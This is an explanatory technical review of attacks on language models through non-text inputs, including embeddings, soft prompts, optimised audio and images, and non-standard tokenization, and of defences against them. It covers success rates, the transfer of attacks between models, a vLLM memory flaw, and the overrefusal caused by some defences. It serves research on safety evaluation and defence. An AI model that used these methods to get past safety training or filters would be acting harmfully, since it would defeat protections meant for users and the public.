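vLLM is an open-source program for running language models on a server. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, an operator can start the server with an option that lets users send embeddings in place of text. In a chat, they can mix vectors with ordinary text in any message, including the system message, where a developer normally puts standing instructions. The option is off by default. The documentation advises operators to enable it only for trusted users, but the stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server. It doesn't mention that vectors can also defeat safety training.

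NVIDIA offers the same option in Dynamo, its software for serving models, and also leaves it off by default. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents it as a "secure alternative" to text, because a customer can convert sensitive text into embeddings before it reaches the server. This protects very little, because the embeddings of an ordinary prompt are rows copied from the model's embedding table, which anyone can download if the model is open. Someone who intercepts the vectors can match each one to its row and recover the text.

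The operator can no longer read what customers send. Dynamo checks the format and size of the vectors, skips the tokeniser and passes them on. NVIDIA's own sample request consists of ten vectors of random numbers, which correspond to no text. At the recommended precision, the 10-megabyte size limit allows roughly 600 vectors for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Schwinn and colleagues used at most 20. If a request contains both text and embeddings, Dynamo ignores the text, so a filter that inspected only the text field would check words that the model never receives.

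The operator could decode the vectors to their nearest tokens and filter those, but Khashabi et al. and Li et al. showed why that is unreliable. A safer method is to replace each vector with the nearest row of the embedding table before the model sees it. This would remove anything hidden between the tokens, but it would also break legitimate soft prompts, because customers could then send only what they could send more directly as text.

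Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial applications such as ChatGPT were mostly available only through natural-language interfaces. A company that keeps its weights secret would also gain little by accepting embeddings, because customers couldn't compute useful ones without its embedding table. Embedding-level access to someone else's server therefore matters mainly for hosted open models. The option in vLLM and Dynamo makes this access easy to provide, but that doesn't show that hosting companies offer it to the public.

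### A conventional vulnerability

The embedding option has already caused a serious security problem, unrelated to the model's behaviour. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a fault in how vLLM loaded the vectors.

A user can send a table of numbers in a compressed form that lists only the nonzero entries and their positions. To expand the table, the server reserves a block of memory and writes each number at its stated position. vLLM didn't properly check that the positions lay inside the table, so an attacker could give one outside it and make the server overwrite memory used for something else. This could crash the server and might have let the attacker run programs on it.

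The first fix, in version 0.11.1, only switched the option off by default, so operators who switched it on were still exposed, according to OSV's January advisory, *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. The flaw left by the first fix now has its own entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026).

Programmers have dealt with this kind of memory flaw for decades. It would be just as dangerous on a server running a weather model, because the harm occurs when the server loads the numbers, before the model uses them. The attack stops working once the server checks the positions. No similar check will stop a soft prompt, because its vectors have the right shape and the server handles them correctly. Installing version 0.13.0 therefore fixes the memory flaw but leaves the model as open to soft prompts as before. The nearest equivalent defense against soft prompts is to train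 the model to withstand altered embeddings.

### Why not just fine-tune the model?

On one view, attacks through embeddings add nothing to what was already possible, because someone who has a model's weights can also retrain it until it stops refusing.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The researchers used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, then tried to restore it with 11 attacks. Five of the attacks were limited to text, and the other six changed embeddings, hidden states or weights.

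The most successful unlearning method reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 70 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The best text attack raised it only to 28 per cent, while the best of the other attacks raised it to 66. Fine-tuning was especially effective, recovering more than 30 percentage points of accuracy with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples against every method that had left the model working well. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

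The objection therefore holds for a person who runs an open model at home and wants harmful answers. Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompts used less memory than fine-tuning, but they didn't let such a person do anything new.

A customer can't change the weights of a hosted model, but if the host accepts embeddings, the customer can compute a soft prompt on a downloaded copy and send it to the server. This usually has little benefit, because computing gradients takes more memory than running a model, so a customer who can do it could usually run an unsafe copy on their own machine. The attack becomes worthwhile when the hosted model has access to things that a local copy doesn't, such as a company's files or tools. It is also worthwhile if people share soft prompts as they share text jailbreaks, which would be easy because one vector for a model of this size takes up about 16 kilobytes. Schwinn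 and colleagues attacked models on their own machines, so these claims about hosted models are inferences from how the interfaces work, not reports of real attacks.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Soft prompts may be more useful to testers than to attackers. When a developer claims that a model has unlearned something, the usual check is to ask the model questions. Wrong answers could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that ordinary text prompts no longer elicit it. A tester who can adjust the input vectors can search for that knowledge much more thoroughly without changing the weights.

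Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions about the books. The original model answered 19 correctly, and the unlearned model answered two. With soft prompts, the unlearned model produced the correct answer to 17. The best result came from using one soft prompt for all the questions and reading possible answers from the model's middle layers as well as its last.

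The comparison favours the attack, because the original model had one try at each question, whereas the attack scored a success if the right answer appeared in any of many replies. Asking the unlearned model each question 100 times, with more randomness than usual and no soft prompt, recovered nearly as much: 27.8 per cent, against 30.9 per cent for the attack. Repeated sampling alone could thus undo most of the apparent forgetting. This still counts against the unlearning method, but it is weaker evidence that the test needs soft prompts.

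A more basic criticism is that a soft prompt can contain the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a benchmark of facts about invented authors, which a model can know only from training on them. They optimised soft prompts to make models produce the correct answers, and recorded how many vectors this took. Llama 2 needed 2.95 vectors on average after it had learned the facts and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven different unlearning methods. A copy never trained on the facts needed 3.07, so the test couldn't distinguish it from the models that had unlearned them.

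Chen and colleagues then made models write strings of random characters. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. No model could have stored these strings, so the information must have come from the vectors.

This is unsurprising given how much information a vector can hold. Each character was one of 94, or about 6.6 bits, so 150 characters carry about 980 bits. Kuratov and colleagues stored about 4,900 bits of text in one vector of the same length, and in another test they stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors for a model with only a billion weights. The answer to a trivia question needs only a tiny part of that capacity, so an optimiser given the answer can encode it in the prompt.

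Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are too powerful for auditing, but they gave the optimiser the answer it was supposed to extract, so their experiments support a narrower conclusion. On the same benchmark of invented authors, Schwinn and colleagues optimised only for the opening "Sure, the answer is", and the model had to supply the rest. In one version of the Harry Potter test, they trained a soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tried it on the others, where it recovered 28.6 per cent of the answers. The soft prompt could hardly have contained those answers, because it wasn't trained on those questions.

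Che and colleagues took a similar precaution. They built each attack to work on any question, so that a success would show what the model knew and not what the attack had added. Across their 65 unlearned models, those vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks. Even the developer of a closed, text-only model can therefore run embedding attacks internally to estimate how well the model would resist prompts that nobody has found yet. The estimate is rough, because the correlations were weaker for a private text attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute. Only pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly predicted that attack's success.

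Fine-tuning was a better worst-case test than embeddings. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. But the fine-tuning attacks trained on biology papers, which could teach a model some of what it had lost, though probably not much in 16 steps. A soft prompt optimized without the answers avoids this problem, so a tester has reason to use both methods.

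Testers can also look for leftover knowledge without steering the model towards any answer. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about the supposedly forgotten material remains in a model's hidden states. In models of up to seven billion parameters, this measure correlated strongly with the success of later attacks. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) translates hidden states into words to predict which of eight unlearning methods an attacker could reverse. It then scores the predictions against attacks whose rules the researchers fixed in advance.

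## Audio and images as continuous inputs

Few services let users submit embeddings, but many accept recordings and photographs. A user can slightly shift the model's input vectors by making tiny changes to one of these files. How much this helps an attacker depends on how the service processes the file before it reaches the language model.

### Three routes for sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace a sound wave. Speech is often recorded at 16,000 samples per second, so a six-second question has 96,000 samples. Systems pass this list to a language model in three main ways.

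The oldest way to give speech to a language model is to transcribe it with a speech recogniser, so that the model receives only text. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems cascaded. Gradients from the model's answer stop at the transcript because it is made of discrete words. The recogniser is itself a neural network with continuous input, so an attacker who has its weights can still use gradients to make it transcribe the wrong words. But a text filter placed after the recogniser checks exactly the words the model will receive.

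A continuous encoder passes audio to a language model without transcribing it into words. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, first converts the recording into a chart of how loud each of 128 frequency bands is over time. An encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper turns the chart into vectors, and a small network called the projector maps those vectors into the language model's embedding space. Gradients can flow from the model's answer back to every sample of the recording, and the audio input contains no text for a filter to check. The operator can transcribe the recording separately and filter the transcript, but the filter and the model then receive different inputs.

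With a codec, the system turns sound into discrete tokens that aren't words. An encoder computes a vector h for each short stretch of sound, and the codec replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook:

q = the k for which the distance between h and e(k) is smallest,

where e(k) is the k-th entry. The model receives the integer q, much as it would for text. Because a tiny change in h usually leaves q the same, no useful gradient passes through this step. A text filter can't help here either, since each integer stands for a fragment of sound and has no meaning in English. Codec tokens therefore come from a finite vocabulary and block gradients, at least formally, but they lack natural-language grounding.

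### Recordings optimised with gradients

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audits Qwen2-Audio using AdvWave-P, a published attack that adds faint noise to a spoken request. The attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients with respect to the sound, but may change each sample of the waveform by at most 0.01, on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1.

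The researchers had a synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests. Qwen2-Audio complied with 0.8 per cent of the plain recordings and 76.7 per cent of those with optimised noise, according to a language model that judged the replies. One of the researchers also labelled 220 replies without knowing which type of recording had prompted each one. Correcting for the judge's errors on this sample raises the 76.7 per cent figure to about 87 per cent. On a subset of 50 requests, a stricter judge lowered the rate from 76 to 64 per cent. The exact rate is uncertain, but by each of these estimates the noise made the model comply with most of the requests.

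The same attack on LLaMA-Omni, another open model, raised compliance only from 41 to 61 per cent, because that model already answered many harmful requests without any noise. Recordings optimised for either model did not work on the other.

Chen and colleagues also divided the noise into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time. The attack's success rate fell to between 5 and 29 per cent, whichever band they removed. However, they removed the band from the noise alone, which only the attacker has as a separate signal. A defender's filter would have to cut the same frequencies out of the speech too, and an attacker who knew about the filter could optimise around it. In a pilot with 20 requests, noise restricted to a random half of the frequencies still succeeded 86 per cent of the time on average, although noise confined to one or two bands did much worse. The audit included no working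 defence, so it has no figure for how many harmless requests a defence would refuse.

### Attacks that only need a voice

Many audio attacks use no gradients. Yu and colleagues instructed a speech synthesiser to deliver jailbreaks in five styles, such as firm, warm or urgent. They tested the audio through the ordinary interfaces of GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on the open model Qwen2.5-Omni.

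Their highest success rate was 98.3 per cent, on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same attack in a plain synthetic voice reached 89.6 per cent, so the manner of delivery added only 8.7 percentage points. In another test, a jailbreak that hides the request inside nested stories succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime 40 per cent of the time as text and 66.7 per cent of the time as speech in the best of the five styles. Choosing the best style after seeing the results makes the attack look more effective than it is. Speech also sometimes did worse than text, as on one set of requests where Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell from 98.9 per cent with text to 84.6 per cent with speech. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are better evidence that delivery can matter than of how much it matters now.

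*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such attacks on ten open models. The attacker could send recordings and hear or read the replies, but had no access to the weights. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all spoken by a synthetic voice. They tried two defences: VoiceShield, a separate classifier that screens the recording, and a defensive system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. The table gives average percentages across the ten models.

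| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Request mixed with harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Request framed as role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Recording altered, best of 20 tries | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Voice or language changed, best of 20 tries | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
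| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

Role-play was the strongest single-try attack, and it works through the words, so an attacker could have typed it. In the "recording altered" test, the researchers kept the words but changed the sound, for example by altering its pitch or speed or by adding noise or echo. That attack therefore depends on something a transcript would leave out. It also had 20 tries per request, so its 22.3 per cent isn't directly comparable with the single-try results.

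The most successful attack is harder to interpret because it varied the language, using machine translation, as well as accent, emotion, age, sex and speaking rate. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English. Some of its success may therefore come from safety training that works less well in other languages, which would be just as much of a problem for typed text.

Both defences made the models refuse more harmless requests. VoiceShield lowered the average success rate of the five attacks from 28.0 to 19.0 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose by almost 14 percentage points. It stopped nearly all the jailbreaks that were simply read aloud, but made almost no difference when the attacker varied the voice and language. The defensive prompt lowered the average success rate to 7.7 per cent, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

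In each of these attacks, the attacker tries different versions of a request and keeps whatever works, as people do with text. None of them uses gradients. Audio allows more versions than text, but changing the voice and language took about 75 seconds per request in total, compared with 12 seconds for role-play.

### Do optimised images transfer?

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that optimised images reliably defeat the safety training of models whose weights the attacker has. To attack a closed model this way, the attacker has to optimise the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

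Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also jailbreak others, using more than 40 open models that accept images and text. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps. Almost none worked on any other model, even one that shared the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once took no more steps and jailbroke all eight, but the image failed on every model outside the group.

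Schaeffer and colleagues did find that image attacks transferred partially between near-copies of a model. When two models had started from identical weights and one had seen extra training data, an image made for the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60, compared with about 87.5 on the original target. Images optimised against eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack, but an attacker rarely has eight close relatives of a closed model. The researchers stressed that they weren't claiming transferable images don't exist.

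They suggested that images may give the optimiser too much freedom. There are far more possible images than short texts, and so many of them work on a given model that the optimiser can easily find one that depends on that model's peculiarities.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a different explanation, based on how networks represent their inputs. Imagine two networks that give the same output for every input x. The first computes an internal list of numbers φ(x) and scores it as w · φ(x). The second holds the same list rotated in space, and its scoring undoes the rotation. Any change to x affects both networks equally. But suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the internal list instead. The first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is a rotation that depends on how the two lists are related. If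 the rotation is random and the attacker chose the best δ for the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. Its average size, as a fraction of the original effect, is about

√(2 / (πH)),

where H is the length of the list. For H = 4,096 this is 1.2 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model more like δ than like x, because each model's projector places images in the embedding space in its own way. They tested this with soft prompts, which also bypass the vocabulary. Soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independently trained models with embeddings of the same length, but transferred well between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model. A shared soft prompt would therefore probably work only on the original model and its close relatives. By contrast, text attacks optimised on two image-and-text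 models had success rates ranging from 0 to 100 per cent on the other models.

The mathematical argument isn't conclusive for images. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the researchers acknowledge. Different models can also take the same image file as input, and adversarial images do transfer between image classifiers. The explanation therefore also depends on the claim about projectors, for which the evidence is experimental. When the researchers skipped the projector and optimised its output vectors directly, the attacks did transfer between models.

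Later attempts to transfer images between models have had mixed results. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) optimised an image on three models and tested it on a fourth. The paper reports transfer, but only one of the four models became clearly less safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies for the images and for a text suffix found with GCG, the token search from 2023.

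| Model tested | No attack | Image made on the other three | GCG text suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 1.9 | 2.3 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9 | 5.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4 | 2.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 18.5 | 31.4 | 33.2 |

The best images made for a single model got unsafe replies from it 65 to 93 per cent of the time. On a model the attacks weren't made for, text worked better than images in all four cases, so the ease of optimising pixels didn't help an attacker who lacked the target's weights.

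*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that images made with its method, UltraBreak, do transfer between models. It attributes the earlier failures to the usual training target, which rewards an exact wording and makes the image fit one model too closely. UltraBreak restricts the image and rewards replies with the right meaning, which broadly fits the argument about excess freedom. The failures of 2024, like those of text attacks before GCG, seem to have reflected the methods of the time at least as much as the models. A developer of a closed system can still expect most optimised images to fail, but the assumption that they always will is not a sound basis for a safety case.

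### Images turned into tokens

If discrete tokens protect text from gradient-based attacks, converting images to tokens might protect images too. Researchers can test this on Chameleon, an open model from Meta that turns each image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook and processes them together with the text tokens.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around the blocked gradient by training a small network that imitates the tokeniser but lets gradients pass through. One version of the network produced embeddings directly, and the other produced a weighted mix of vocabulary entries. They optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on how strange the image could look.

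With the imitation tokeniser in place, the two kinds of attack image succeeded on 70.0 and 71.3 per cent of requests, compared with 2.5 per cent for no attack. But images uploaded to a working Chameleon system must pass through the real tokeniser. When the researchers restored it, the images made with direct embeddings never succeeded, while those made with the weighted mix succeeded on 47.5 per cent of requests. GCG, which searched over text for the same model, succeeded on 63.8 per cent.

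Quantisation, the rounding to codebook entries, defeated one attack completely and left the other less effective than a text search. The other attack still succeeded on 47.5 per cent of requests, although a slight change to one of its settings reduced this to 7.8 per cent. Rando and colleagues described it as the first attack of its kind and expected better ones to follow.

In February 2026, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues reported a stronger test in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. They kept the real tokeniser but computed gradients as if rounding left each vector unchanged. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 2 of its 255 steps of brightness. With a tokeniser called UniTok, average accuracy at naming what was in an image fell from 84.1 per cent to zero. The accuracy of a chatbot that used UniTok to answer questions about images fell from 66.9 per cent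 to 10.0 per cent.

Making a model get an image wrong is easier than making it give harmful instructions, so these results don't directly update the 47.5 per cent figure for Chameleon. But they show that quantisation alone gives very little protection against small changes to pixels. In a few examples, the researchers also made the chatbot write sentences they had chosen, including a request to transfer money to a bank account.

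A person who types a prompt chooses its tokens, and the text tokeniser follows fixed rules. An image tokeniser first runs the pixels through a neural network that responds smoothly to small changes, so an attacker can use the network's gradients to push a vector across the boundary between one codebook entry and the next. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that their attacks on one image tokeniser changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens, though the image looked almost the same to a person. This happened even when the attack failed to change the model's final answer.

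The same reasoning should apply to audio codecs, because they also put a continuous encoder before the codebook, but there is less evidence for sound. Feng and colleagues describe an attack on SpeechGPT, which uses discrete speech tokens. The attacker searched for harmful token sequences and then synthesised sound that would produce them.

### From a laboratory file to a real system

Optimised noise must still work after any processing the file goes through before it reaches the model. Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that saving an image, which rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, could break their attack. They fixed this by adding a little random noise during optimisation, so that the attack no longer depended on exact pixel values. Compression probably causes similar problems for audio attacks. A traditional telephone line, for example, carries little above 3,400 hertz, and in the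 Qwen2-Audio audit, removing only the highest band of the noise left a success rate of 5 per cent. An attacker who expected a telephone line could try to optimise the noise within its frequency range, though the audit did not test this.

Poor sound quality can also help an attacker. Some of the altered recordings that Feng and colleagues tested had added noise, echo or compression, and together these alterations made the models more compliant. This may be because the models' safety training included few such recordings.

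Room echo, background noise and the microphone's limits distort an attack played through a loudspeaker. Feng and colleagues did not test playback, but they cite work by Sadasivan and colleagues that simulates such distortions during optimisation so that the attack can survive them. Playback would matter most for assistants that listen in public places, where someone other than the user could play the sound.

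The strongest practical limit on these attacks is that most attackers don't have the weights of closed models. The audio attack on Qwen2-Audio didn't work on other models, and neither did most optimised images. But an attacker may not need all the weights. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could steer a chatbot's description of an image using only the tokeniser's encoder, by making the image's vectors resemble those of a different image. Image tokenisers and speech encoders are often public, and developers reuse them. A company that builds a secret language model on a public encoder may therefore be more exposed than one that keeps both secret.

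### Transcription as a safeguard

An operator could avoid much of this by using the oldest method, which gives the language model only a transcript. The user then controls perhaps twenty words instead of 96,000 audio samples. A warm or urgent voice has no effect on the model because the transcript doesn't record tone. Faint noise can do harm only by changing the words the recogniser writes, and a filter can check those words. The operator can also keep a log that people can read. Earlier studies reviewed by Feng and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks read aloud are particularly effective against systems with no transcript to inspect.

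Transcription brings back the weaknesses of text along with its strengths. Role-play, the best single-try attack on the ten open models, would still work through a transcript. An attacker could also make the speech recogniser transcribe a command that a person in the room doesn't hear. The log would contain the command but no sign that the user never said it, so the operator would need the recording to investigate.

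Cascaded systems, which transcribe speech before passing it to a language model, discard everything in the sound except the words. Yu and colleagues list tone and emotion among the losses, and mention clinical triage as one use for models that process audio directly. If a caller says "I'm fine" in a frightened voice, the transcript omits the fear, so losing tone can reduce safety as well as convenience. Music, a cough or an alarm in the background would also disappear, and a recogniser that handles some accents badly would pass its mistakes on to the model.

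If a speech recogniser transcribes a recording only for the filter, and the model still receives the audio, the model still gets the speaker's tone. But this loses the main benefit of transcription, because optimised noise in the audio could affect the model without changing a word of the transcript.

A compromise would be to send the model the transcript with a few labels from a fixed list, such as "distressed", "whispering" or "alarm in background". An attacker who fooled the classifier that assigns the labels could only make it choose a wrong one, which carries a few bits and means the same to the filter as to the model. A short list would miss much of what a voice conveys, and a longer one would give attackers more labels to exploit.

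## Filters, certificates and adversarial training when the input is not text

Most existing defences assume text, but they rely on different features of it, and some adapt to sound and vectors much better than others.

### Filters that expect text

Prompts found by GCG, the token search from 2023, mostly look like gibberish, and a perplexity filter catches them by blocking improbable text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used a language model to score each prompt of n tokens by

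−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens).

The researchers scored prompts by how improbable their text was and blocked any that scored higher than every request in a set of plain harmful requests. A stricter version scored each stretch of ten tokens separately. Both versions blocked at least 99 per cent of GCG prompts on each of five models. When the researchers made GCG optimise for probable text as well, only about 20 per cent of its prompts passed the stricter version. However, that version also blocked 9 per cent of ordinary prompts, and it cannot detect jailbreaks written in fluent English.

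A perplexity filter needs a probability for each token. Codec tokens for sound come from a finite list, so a model trained on them could supply these probabilities. Raw waveforms and embeddings are not drawn from a finite list. A model can still estimate how typical a recording is, but the estimate changes smoothly with the recording, so an attacker with the weights can follow gradients towards noise that passes the filter and jailbreaks the model. Text optimisers struggled to do both at once, but Jain and colleagues would expect an image optimiser to manage it quickly.

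Paraphrasing requires an input that can be reworded without changing its meaning. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt, which usually kept the request but dropped the attack's odd tokens. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79 per cent to 5, the same as for harmful requests with no attack, but the models' answers to ordinary prompts became 10 to 15 per cent worse. Defenders have tried something similar with images, using a generative model to encode and redraw each picture, but attackers who know the process can usually optimise their images to get past it. For speech, the closest equivalent is to transcribe the recording and read the words out in a synthetic voice, which loses the speaker's tone. Paraphrasing can't be applied to a sequence of embeddings that matches no words.

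Text classifiers need words, so for recordings an operator can use a classifier trained on sound, such as VoiceShield. But VoiceShield made almost no difference when attackers varied the voice and language. Another option is a classifier on the model's hidden states, where text, sound and images have all become the same kind of vector. It accepts any input, but an attacker with the weights can optimise against the model and the classifier together. According to Jain and colleagues, attackers have broken the detectors proposed for image classifiers even when the detector's weights were secret.

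A classifier on the output doesn't depend on the form of the input. If a distorted recording makes a model write instructions for a weapon, the instructions are still in words. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system with one classifier for the prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on two models, which they attributed partly to layered checks of this kind. For a voice assistant, the operator would have to transcribe the spoken answer or check the text before the system turns it into speech.

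### One string, many token sequences

Even in a text-only system, the string a filter checks may not determine which tokens the model receives. The Llama 3 tokeniser divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary and spell the same word. A text box always produces the standard division, but a user who can submit token numbers directly can choose any division that spells the word.

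Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that three open models still understood text split into tokens in non-standard ways, but refused harmful requests less reliably when they were split this way. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were. On one set of requests, Llama 3's average rose from 0.02 to 0.28 with the wording unchanged, while GCG, an attack that adds an optimised suffix to the request, raised it only to 0.07. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, missed 16 per cent of the requests when given the same non-standard tokens, compared with 3 per cent under standard tokenization.

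Geh and colleagues suggest that models learn to understand many ways of dividing text into tokens during their long initial training, whereas safety training is much shorter and uses only the standard division. Jain and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2023, when they tried random re-division as a defence. It lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79 to 52 per cent, but it also raised the model's rate of compliance with plain harmful requests from 6 to 11 per cent.

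A filter that does its own tokenisation would classify these requests as accurately as any others. But the model would receive a different sequence of tokens from the one the filter checked, and a log of the text alone wouldn't record the difference. The operator can prevent this mismatch by accepting only strings, or by converting submitted tokens back into text and tokenising it again. Geh and colleagues point out that the second method can lose information, because some tokens share a spelling. Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs. The loss could inconvenience a customer who chose particular tokens for a reason, but the model would again receive the standard tokenisation, which its safety training covered.

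### A guarantee from five checks

Unlike the defences so far, which have only test results, the certificate described earlier gives a guarantee. It works by checking shortened versions of a prompt, a procedure that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

Suppose an attacker adds four tokens to the end of an eight-token harmful request. The operator doesn't know how many tokens the attacker added but has decided to guard against up to four. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt and on the versions with the last one, two, three and four tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these five versions, the operator rejects the prompt. Whichever four tokens the attacker chose, the shortest version is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter flags that request on its own. The operator therefore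 doesn't need to test every possible choice of four tokens, which would be impractical because there are far too many.

In general, if P is the request, a is the added text and d is the largest number of tokens the procedure removes, then

probability that erase-and-check flags P + a ≥ probability that the filter flags P

for every a of at most d tokens. A tester can therefore measure the guaranteed detection rate without any attacks, by running the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter. A small classifier trained for the purpose flagged all 120 of its test requests.

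The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table gives the count for the twelve-token example and for a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 20 added.

| Position of the added tokens | What the procedure removes | Checks, 12 tokens (up to 4 added) | Checks, 100 tokens (up to 20 added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last tokens, one more each time | 5 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block up to the limit | 43 | 1,811 |
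| Scattered anywhere | Every set of tokens up to the limit | 794 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues' small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt to guard against only six scattered tokens. Each check can also raise a false alarm, but with Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the procedure accepted 97 per cent of safe prompts.

The guarantee covers only requests that the filter recognises as harmful in their plain form. Schwinn and colleagues bypassed the filter by wording the request blandly and using optimised tokens to convey the harmful aim. This didn't contradict the theorem, because the filter would not have flagged the bland wording without those tokens.

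The argument doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. It would still hold if the attacker added four vectors that match no words, because removing them would leave the original request for the filter to recognise. But the guarantee requires the attack to be in separate pieces of the input, so it doesn't cover changes to the embeddings of the request itself.

### Certifying a small ball

Researchers use a different method, randomised smoothing, for changes spread over the whole input. The defender makes many copies of a recording or image, adds random noise to each, runs a classifier on them all and takes the majority answer. A slight change to the original hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

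The standard result, due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, gives a radius within which no change can overturn the majority. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a classifier choosing between "harmful" and "harmless" gives the majority answer on a share p of noisy copies, the radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The guarantee covers infinitely many changes, but only those that keep the input within distance R of the original.

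For audio, this ball can be very small. If a defender adds noise with σ = 0.01, on the usual scale from −1 to 1, to a six-second question with 96,000 samples, and 99 per cent of the noisy copies get the same answer, then R = 0.01 × 2.33, or about 0.023. The attack on Qwen2-Audio described earlier could change every sample by up to 0.01, for a total change of up to 0.01 × √96,000, or about 3.1. That is more than 130 times the certified radius, although the defender's noise is about as loud as the attacker's. To certify against the full attack, the defender would need σ of about 1.3, which would drown out the speech.

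Kumar and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote over the shortened prompts instead of treating one alarm as enough. They proved that the vote can guarantee protection against at most d/2 added tokens, which would be two in the example above. Erase-and-check can rely on a single alarm because one of the shortened prompts is exactly the original request. Randomised smoothing can't, because none of the noisy copies will exactly match the clean recording.

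### Training against altered embeddings

Continuous inputs can also help the defender. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for an input that makes the current model misbehave, then adjusts the weights so that the model responds safely. On images, each search may take only one to ten gradient steps. A single attack on text could take hours, even on several graphics processors, so Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts that people had already written. The GCG attack still succeeded against the resulting model at least 95 per cent of the time.

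Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, searched among embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from a harmful request x and uses ten gradient steps to find a small change δ to its embeddings that makes a harmful answer likelier. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

−log p(refusal | e(x) + δ) + log p(harmful answer | e(x) + δ),

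where e(x) stands for the original embeddings. A further term trains the model on ordinary conversations, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The change to each token's embedding is at most 5 to 10 per cent of the average length of an embedding.

R2D2, an earlier method that uses GCG during training, needs 2,570 passes through the model to compute one attack, while CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAT reduces the number of passes over a whole training run by a factor of at least 299. The difference in cost is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), a later comparison, estimates that training the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr costs about $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

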